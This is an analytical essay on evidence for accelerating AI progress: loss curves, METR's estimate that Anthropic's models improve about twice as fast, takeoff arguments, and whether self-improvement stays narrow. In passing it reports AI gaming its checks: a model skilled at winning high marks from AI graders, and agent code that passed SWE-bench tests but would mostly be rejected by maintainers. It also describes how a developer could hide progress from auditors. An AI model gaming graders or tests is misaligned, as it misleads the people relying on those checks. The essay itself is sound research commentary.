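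A falling loss is much weaker evidence of skill at work outside programming, partly because loss is an average over tokens that differ greatly in importance. Most tokens in a program are routine, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, while a few reflect design decisions. Suppose 1% of the tokens reflect design decisions, and the model's average loss on them falls from 4 to 2. That is a large improvement, but it lowers overall loss by only 0.02. Overall loss would fall by about the same amount if the model learned nothing about design but its loss on the routine tokens fell from 0.50 to 0.48. OpenAI's curve doesn't distinguish these two cases, even for programming.

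A base model that predicts the text of contracts well still has to learn how to draft one for a client. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as letting it access that knowledge, and the scaffold as letting it apply that knowledge. Much of law and management lacks a good grader for the later training, so a better base model may add less there than in mathematics.

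In 2026, loss on code fell much faster without a break in broad indices, which is roughly what a narrow acceleration would look like. But METR's hypothesis about output tokens explains the same pattern without any narrowing, and the results in mathematics show that the gains extended beyond code. Loss figures for several kinds of text would help to choose between these explanations. If loss on medical and legal text fell as sharply as loss on code, the improvement in base models would be broad, regardless of the effects of later training. If only loss on code broke from its trend, the case for a narrow acceleration would be considerably stronger.

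### Does a faster fall mean a self-sustaining loop?

A faster fall in loss doesn't show that AI progress has become self-sustaining, because OpenAI's outside inputs were not fixed. If gw is right, a large increase in the compute behind its base models was one of the main causes of the break in the curve. The curve also doesn't measure how much research speeds up as models improve, and a self-improvement loop depends on that speedup.

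METR's fit can't show a self-sustaining loop, because such a loop would keep gaining speed, and the fit's straight line after February 2026 describes only a single change of speed. Under the scaling law, though, even a straight-line fall in loss means that effective compute is growing by larger and larger factors. How much larger depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown, and Pachocki lists this among the difficulties with using loss.

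The assumed floor can determine whether algorithmic progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. For example, three hypothetical models trained a year apart with the same compute might have losses of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.62. If the floor is zero, the reducible loss fell by 7% in the first year and 5% in the second, so progress slowed. If the floor is 0.60, the reducible loss fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and then to 0.02, which are drops of 50% and 60%, so progress sped up. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so even a longer curve at fixed compute might not show whether progress is speeding up.

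A self-improvement loop could also run without lowering pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's base models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then help build still better models under a limit on how low pretraining loss may go. Companies might also discover better pretraining methods and leave them unused while the limit lasted, so their ability to build stronger models would grow while the published loss stayed flat.

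A company could also hide progress deliberately. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its average loss is infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

Pachocki's own forecast comes closer to describing a self-improvement loop. His post suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has already brought to mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. If AI made those advances, and the resulting models made even larger advances with the same chips, the process would be self-sustaining. The losses published so far are compatible with that future, but they would look much the same if OpenAI had simply fixed its pretraining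 in 2026 and caught up.

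## What faster benchmark progress shows about takeoff speed

OpenAI's loss curve can't show how much of the improvement came from AI. In autumn 2026, METR studied that question more directly by working inside Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, wrote the next day that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

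Cotra's extrapolation is about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Getting there from benchmark scores takes five steps:

1. Scores are rising faster.
2. Ability is rising faster too.
3. AI is causing the faster rise.
4. AI's effect will keep growing.
5. Takeoff will be fast.

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Someone who is 80% confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident of the whole argument. (Takeoff could still be fast for some other reason.)

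### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's report. The team did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, holding about fifteen interviews with staff and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR's access, which Mowshowitz quotes it as calling "unprecedented", included scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

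METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

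METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, it would have reached 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI is multiplying the pace by about 1.7 rather than 2. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

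Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is causing most of the current acceleration.

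METR disclosed some possible influences on its judgement. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

In the redacted public version of a report, from August, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The redaction left out important detail. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

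A doubling matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra explains it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

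### Are the scores rising faster?

Scores are probably rising faster, but the size of the change depends heavily on the analysis. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and it fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

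The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support the argument that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then kept rising at the old rate. The unreleased models are evidence against this, since adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

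To see how much the result depends on the trend line, dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well. Changing the slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to use it, gave a ratio of 1.69. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend was 34.8 points a year, steeper than with them. That difference can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs.

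According to dprkay, METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, but a jump followed by a moderately steeper line is harder to rule out. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast as it used to be, but was only about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. If so, the recent acceleration was sharper than METR's single line suggests, and the average speedup over the year was smaller.

Changing the test can also change the measured pace of progress. In January 2026, METR replaced the task suite it uses to estimate time horizons (METR, 2026). The new suite lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. For the same models, this means horizons grew about tenfold a year on the old tasks and about seventeenfold on the new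 ones. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, so neither figure is precise enough to show a modest acceleration.

### Is ability rising faster too?

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader capability uncertain. Public data give some reason to think the acceleration is uneven.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a test of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, used each curve to predict later results, and repeated the test as it added data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a specific date.

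Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for those that don't. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate.

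WeirdML V2 was the exception. A single straight line fitted its results best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like these.

This exception matters because WeirdML V2 is a programming benchmark, so faster progress in every kind of programming should have appeared there too. The improvement may instead have been greatest where models can use tools, run their code and try again. That would be narrower than a general improvement in coding, and a smaller step towards ability in medicine or management. However, WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a real change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where answers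 are easy to check. Showing a broad acceleration would require similar evidence from other fields, and Epoch AI says it would like to include benchmarks for them.

AI models have shorter time horizons on real work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI measured about 12 minutes.

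A gap of that size doesn't by itself count against acceleration. If the horizon on real work were always a thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both would double equally often. More importantly, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations predicted, so the gap widened. Four months is a short time, and the comparison uses almost no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Still, the claim that faster benchmark progress means faster growth in ability needs this kind of evidence, and this evidence weighs against it.

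Benchmarks can also hide improvement. METR notes in its assessment that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Consistent with this, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that research ability is getting harder to measure. Acceleration on well-specified tasks could therefore be larger than the scores show, even if acceleration elsewhere is smaller.

### Did AI cause it?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's acceleration may have little to do with AI helping researchers. The industry's best ECI score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet.

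When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the 2024 change was in OpenAI's scores. The slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. That later change is visible in the ordinary ECI, without Anthropic's unreleased models. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the industry isn't moving at four times its original pace. On this reading, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes and reached Anthropic later.

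Industry totals can mislead in a similar way when one company overtakes another. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and its share of the total had increased. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 9 and triples every year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their total goes from 10 to 37 to 181, so its growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold even though neither company's growth has sped up.

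METR partly answers nostalgebraist by accepting that non-AI factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but it thinks AI is the main reason that progress is still fast. OpenAI's faster pace also persisted after 2024, so persistence alone doesn't support METR's explanation. The evidence that might support it is redacted, and even the people closest to that evidence disagree about the cause. Of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring as a major cause. Another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

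nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public scores well, but it leaves open why reinforcement learning would have sped up Anthropic's progress a year or so after OpenAI's. It is also compatible with some help from AI, since agents can build training tasks and debug training runs. METR's judgement deserves considerable weight because its staff saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not. A mixture seems most likely, with reinforcement learning important at the start and AI assistance more important later, but the public scores can't show the proportions.

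### How much faster are researchers?

If AI is speeding up progress, it must be making researchers more productive, and there are several estimates of how much. METR (2026) surveyed people about the effect of AI tools on their work, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated research productivity from the amount of code Anthropic produces. The table compares their results with Anthropic's own figures.

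| Source | What it measures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Code merged per engineer per day | 8× |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Self-reported output | 4× |
| METR's survey | Self-reported speed | 3× |
| METR's survey | Self-reported value of work | 1.4–2× |
| Kwa | Research output per researcher, from coding agents alone | About 2.5× |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Someone who finishes a report three times as fast doesn't produce three times the value if the report wasn't the most important part of the job. METR expected speed gains to overstate value gains for this reason.

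Self-reports are also unreliable. In METR's experiment with open-source programmers in early 2025, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. In a later experiment (METR, 2026), returning participants took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time. The true benefit could be much larger, because some programmers no longer want to work without AI and the experiment misses the tasks for which they most want it.

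Anthropic's fourfold figure has similar problems. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. The fourfold figure comes from a later poll, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic information about it, such as the question asked and how long people spent answering.

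The amount of code is a more objective measure, but it doesn't measure research, which also involves reading, thinking, choosing experiments and interpreting results. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a web interface for watching agents work and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

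Kwa tries to work out how much research the extra code could represent. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas model,

research uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time originally spent on coding)

If researchers spent half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code gives about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5), even if AI helps with nothing else.

Kwa finds that the research uplift is close to three whether or not extra code can easily make up for a lack of other work. If code is of little use without more of everything else, researchers would have moved their time away from coding. Eight times as much code would then mean that coding had become about 23 times faster, which would free many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour would need to produce only about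 four times as much code.

The share of time spent on coding matters more. The same formula gives 1.9 if researchers originally spent 30% of their time on coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable, and admits substantial uncertainty about it.

Programmers with AI also wrote more lines for each task, somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many in the early-2025 experiment. Adjusting for this with a central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold. The research uplift is then only 1.8 to 2.1 in a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Kwa still considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, because most of the growth in code came after AI was already writing the majority of it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

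Even a real research uplift of 2.5 wouldn't make AI models improve 2.5 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to find how large the uplift would have to be:

- For overall progress to double without faster growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency has to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3.
- If experiments and labour matter about equally, speeding up efficiency gains by some factor requires the square of that factor in labour, or 4 to 9 times as much.
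- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary uplift has risen to perhaps 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff now report informally. It is much higher than Kwa's estimate. If we start from a labour uplift of 2.5 and follow the same steps forwards, efficiency would grow about 1.6 times as fast. Cotra's figures imply that efficiency normally provides between half and two thirds of progress, so overall progress would be only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast.

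Timing may explain part of the difference, since Kwa used figures from the second quarter of 2026 and Anthropic's staff had stronger models by October. Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with coding. If it made other work just 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Some of the difference could also arise because reinforcement learning, hiring or measurement error accounts for more of METR's doubling than METR thinks. Informal self-reports are weak evidence for a claim as large as a tenfold uplift.

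### Will the effect grow?

By default, Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers more, and those researchers to then improve AI even faster. Some evidence suggests the effect is already growing. Respondents to METR's survey thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. Those figures are recollections and guesses, but the amount of code at Anthropic also rose, from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times a quarter later.

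However, AI's growing effect on researchers need not make progress accelerate. By Cotra's own argument, AI has to provide more and more labour just to keep progress at twice its old pace. Whether it provides enough to speed progress up further depends on the strength of the feedback loop, which, by the rough estimates available, was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration until mid-2026.

Mowshowitz concludes from METR's report that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This would reassure people who expect a fast takeoff if they could see the analysis, but Anthropic redacted it. dprkay lists several inputs that can't keep growing as they have. The OpenAI researchers who use AI most seem to have doubled their spending on it in 36 days last summer, to about $7,500 a day each. At that rate, each would be spending $240,000 a day within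 six months. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of the list price, it could afford only a few more doublings. The share of training compute that companies use for reinforcement learning may already be too high to double again.

The last step, from a growing effect to a fast takeoff, concerns a period that hasn't begun. Takeoff starts with roughly human-level research ability, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Extrapolating present trends could underestimate progress after takeoff starts, because human researchers would no longer limit the pace. It could also overestimate progress, because a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still have to wait for its experiments. METR's estimate of the pace in 2026 can't show which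 effect would be larger.

### Three futures that look alike

A fast takeoff requires progress to go on accelerating, but a few months of data may not distinguish that from much milder changes. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year, and then something changed. In this invented example, the index might follow any of three paths:

- **A one-off jump.** It gains 6 points at once and then rises at the old 15 points a year.
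- **A steeper line.** It rises by 30 points a year from then on.
- **A continuing acceleration.** It starts at 15 points a year, and that yearly pace itself increases by 6 points every month.

The table gives the total number of points gained since the change.

| Months since the change | One-off jump | Steeper line | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
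| 5 | 12.3 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 22.5 | 31.5 |
| 12 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 51.0 |

Suppose the company tests four models in months 3 to 6, when each path is still within about two points of the steeper line. If chance typically moves each score by three points, independently of the others, a line fitted to the four scores has a standard error of about 16 points a year. That is larger than the difference between the old pace and the doubled one. Testing two more models, in months 9 and 12, reduces the error to about 5 points a year, and by then the paths are far apart. Testing four more models in the original three months would help much less.

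After a one-time jump, progress returns to its previous rate, with models a few months ahead of the previous trend. A steeper trend line means every later milestone arrives sooner, but the rate of progress need not keep rising from year to year. Only continuing acceleration resembles the start of a fast takeoff, and it could also turn out to be temporary.

More scores from Anthropic will show which path it is on, if its benchmarks still contain tasks that the best models fail. Comparing models of similar size and training compute can test the jump sooner. If most of the gain came from moving to the larger Mythos models, progress among models of the same size should look much steadier.

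Identifying the cause of the faster progress requires different data. If nostalgebraist is right that the cause is the late arrival of reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should stay roughly constant from here, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should rise again some months after its researchers receive a much better model. OpenAI's should rise too, since its researchers also rely heavily on agents. A second rise at both companies would be hard to explain by the late arrival of reinforcement learning.

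Epoch AI could check whether the acceleration is broad by repeating its test with more results from WeirdML V2 and with benchmarks from fields where answers are hard to check. Finding out whether the acceleration is self-sustaining would require observing a company whose staff and compute had stopped growing. If the company's models still improved at an accelerating rate, AI would have to be responsible. No leading company is likely to choose to stop growing, but a shortage of chips or money could force one to.

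## Whether self-improvement could stay narrow

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast applied only to well-specified tasks. Progress on other kinds of work might soon catch up, or might lag for a long time. The argument for a long lag is that AI research contains many tasks a computer can easily check, and training improves performance most on such tasks. Much other valuable work is hard to check, and little data shows how to do it. On this argument, AI could get steadily better at improving AI without gaining nearly as much elsewhere.

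*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside an isolated data centre to get excellent benchmark scores that mean little outside it. He expects AI to become broadly capable eventually, but only through use in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

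### AI research has plenty of work that is easy to check

Kernel speed and the time a training run takes to reach a given loss can both be measured. Patel thinks solving well-scoped problems matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want to understand something, so they value a long list of proved conjectures less than a good new concept. AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and don't much mind if nobody can explain why it works. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because others had already identified its main ingredient, attention. AI is already good at connecting known ideas.

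However, AI hasn't visibly sped up public progress on optimisation problems, even where results are easy to check. In August, Cunningham and Rush (2026) examined seven long-running optimisation problems for METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* and found no clear acceleration in any of them, which they call "somewhat of a puzzle". The open-source chess engine Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gain is attributed to AI. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, became 13.1% faster in its 2024 release and only 0.6% faster in 2025. AI contributed to five NanoGPT records, but these made up a fairly small share of overall progress.

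One of the seven problems has since changed substantially. It concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the true value is 2.25. That drop is about fifty times the previous six combined. But the exponent concerns extremely large matrices, so the result is better evidence of skill at mathematics than of faster training.

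AI research probably contains plenty of checkable work, but there is surprisingly little public evidence that AI is already speeding that work up. Secrecy may partly explain this. AI companies have good reasons not to publish methods that make training cheaper, and Anthropic's limits on how much Claude Fable 5 would help with building frontier models also hold back public progress. OpenAI did report that GPT-5.6 Sol had run a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

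### Training helps most where checks are cheap

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton argues that AI could plausibly surpass humans at math well before it can automate most work. His essay, *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, was written after AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI for board games and video games, where a computer can score every attempt. AI has made less impressive progress at running a small business.

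Reed adds that developers seem to teach new skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds reinforcement learning environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If training on one task improved most others, developers would have less need for such specific environments.

But work that can't be checked now can become checkable. A commenter on Hilton's essay guessed that the Olympiad results came from AI that had learned to check ordinary written proofs without translating them into a formal language. If AI can learn to judge written arguments reliably in mathematics, it might learn to do so in software, and perhaps in other fields where mistakes are easier to spot than to avoid. Hilton agreed that formal proofs probably hadn't driven the results, but he suspected that training still relied on problems with known answers,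 which people can't supply once AI is better than they are.

This objection is stronger for mathematics than for other fields, because a wrong step in a proof is wrong for every reader, while two good lawyers may disagree about a contract. GPT-6.2 Astra's skill at getting high marks from AI graders also suggests that AI judgement is still a poor substitute for a real check.

### Much valuable work leaves little to practise on

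Programming is unusual because the web contains the work itself, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to write it. For most jobs, Reed points out, the web contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps someone took. Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion, for example, but isn't great at playing it. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up funding). He guesses that without the internet, teaching AI to program as well as it does now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work, and he thinks most other jobs are in that position today.

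Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulation might provide them, but Reed doubts that it can replace real experience, for two reasons. An AI in a data centre can't tell whether simulated practice improves the real skill unless it can see real results. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist yet, since nobody knows which product customers will prefer until someone offers them a choice. Reed takes this second point from the economist Friedrich Hayek and illustrates it with the board game Twilight Imperium, where the strategies he spends weeks preparing fail within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected.

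Companies can collect the data they lack, and Reed agrees that deployment would supply it. Hilton expects companies to pay for slow, expensive feedback once a task is valuable enough, and finds it plausible that building the infrastructure would put such work two to five years or more behind mathematics. A shortage of data is therefore a good reason to expect a delay but a weak reason to expect AI to stay narrow afterwards.

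AI might also learn on the job, as a new manager does, instead of training on a million recorded meetings. Reed replies that researchers couldn't recognise a good algorithm for this kind of learning without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That seems too strong, because a laboratory already has many unfamiliar problems, including games like those in ARC-AGI-3. An algorithm that learned quickly on all of them might still fail at negotiation, but its success would be a reason to try it there.

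### One model does many jobs

Companies use the same base models for many kinds of work, so a cheaper way to pretrain them can help with contracts and medical notes as well as code. The formal model, however, treats narrow and broad capability as separate.

The company still decides how to use the compute it saves. Suppose it uses 60 units of compute for pretraining and 40 for reinforcement learning with checkable tasks, and AI then triples the efficiency of pretraining. If the company keeps using 60 units for pretraining, it gets a base model that would previously have needed 180. It could instead use 20 units to get the same base model as before and put the other 80 into reinforcement learning, double the previous amount. Nearly all the benefit might then go to checkable tasks.

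A company racing to automate its own research might well choose to keep the gains narrow. Reed thinks the industry has already narrowed its aims from general intelligence to coding and AI research. But a company would also have a strong financial reason to pursue broader gains, because it needs revenue to pay for chips and data and would lose some if it neglected everything except AI research and programming.

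### Does good research need broad ability?

Opponents of the narrow view also doubt that AI could be excellent at research and poor at most other things. Research at a leading company involves planning months ahead, judging which results to trust and deciding which projects to drop. The self-improvement loop may stall without these skills, and an AI that has them should be useful for much else. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The word "leads" suggests that Claude does more than carry out instructions.

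However, AI may not need much of this ability to speed up research. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. Much AI research may not need them either.

An AI with excellent research judgement might not have good judgement elsewhere. According to Redwood Research, judgement currently carries over poorly between fields, and people who choose experiments well don't always hire well. Doing a researcher's whole job probably requires broad ability, but speeding up progress may not, because AI can contribute a great deal by doing only parts of the job.

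Breadth could also come from many AI systems together. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* argues that general ability can emerge from specialised tools working together, even if no single tool is general, and that coordinating them is just another task. On this view, an AI researcher that could only train models would still make the whole system broad if it could train a specialist for any job on request. Each specialist would be expensive to train, but a company could copy it cheaply and let later systems delegate work to it.

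### Building practice for other fields

Those specialists would need tasks to practise on. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that supplies such tasks. Its companies divide the economy into sectors and then into ever smaller specialities, such as buying a foreign company with borrowed money. They hire an expert to design a realistic version of each job, with confidential documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them.

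AI agents can speed up this process, starting with the expert interviews. Narrow skill can then lead to broad skill. AI gets better at building training environments, which is part of AI research, and those environments make models better at finance, law or medicine. invertedpassion still expects the result to be jagged, with models much stronger at some tasks than at others.

But the environments still depend on experts. Suppose one takes 40 hours of engineering and 5 hours of an expert's time. If AI does all the engineering, the human time falls from 45 hours to 5, so the same number of human hours produces nine times as many environments. After that, better engineering can't reduce the human time. Slow feedback also limits progress. If it takes two years to find out whether a business decision was good, five rounds of learning from mistakes take ten years, however many agents work in parallel.

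AI might overcome the first limit by setting its own exercises. Students reading a textbook often think of questions they can't yet answer. Asking such a question takes less expertise than answering it, and answering it prepares the student to ask a harder one. An AI that could do this in any field would need far less help from experts, but might need a lot of computing power.

But besides good questions, training needs a way to recognise good answers, which often requires knowledge of the field. Without that knowledge, the AI may learn to score well in a simulated office but fail in a real one. This happens even in programming, which has some of the best automatic checks. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

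People also disagree about how much better environments would speed up progress. In an earlier post, Redwood Research mostly dismissed the idea that they would push progress above trend. A reader replied on its blog that AI-built environments seemed a plausible route to self-improvement. The post had extrapolated that in about three years, AI would be able to complete half of easily checked, month-long tasks. By March 2026, Redwood Research thought public models could already do this on software tasks that needed few new ideas. Progress on such tasks was faster than the post had extrapolated, though this doesn't show that better environments were the reason.

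The argument from training environments is the best reason to doubt that AI would stay narrow for long. It assumes only that companies keep doing what they already do and that AI makes this work cheaper. But it supports gains that come one field at a time, and fields with scarce experts and slow results would probably come last.

### Where AI has sped up discovery

In March 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that it was unclear which tasks models would master that year beyond code and using a computer through typed commands. Mathematics turned out to be one of them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. The 2026 results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859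 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. About 63% of the results were full solutions, and each cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

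Patel thinks AI's progress has leaned towards the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples. Counts of AI results don't support that example. Only 21% of the OpenAI results were counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

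Computer security has changed quickly too. Cunningham and Rush report that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026. AI discovered at least 18 of the 39. Disclosures for cURL, a tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. The practical effect is harder to judge. The share of cURL's disclosures that were of higher severity grew from the year before, but in one database that covers all software, the number of flaws known to have been exploited rose only 10% in the first half of 2026, while total disclosures rose 45%. Exploitation can come months or years after disclosure, so that gap may close.

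Publicly visible progress sped up in mathematics and security, but mostly not on the optimisation problems most like AI research. This is some evidence against the view that gains will stay within AI research. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent much more on AI for finding security flaws, that some fields may suit AI better, and that companies may hide their algorithmic discoveries. Any of these explanations could be right, but the gains in mathematics and security would still extend beyond AI research.

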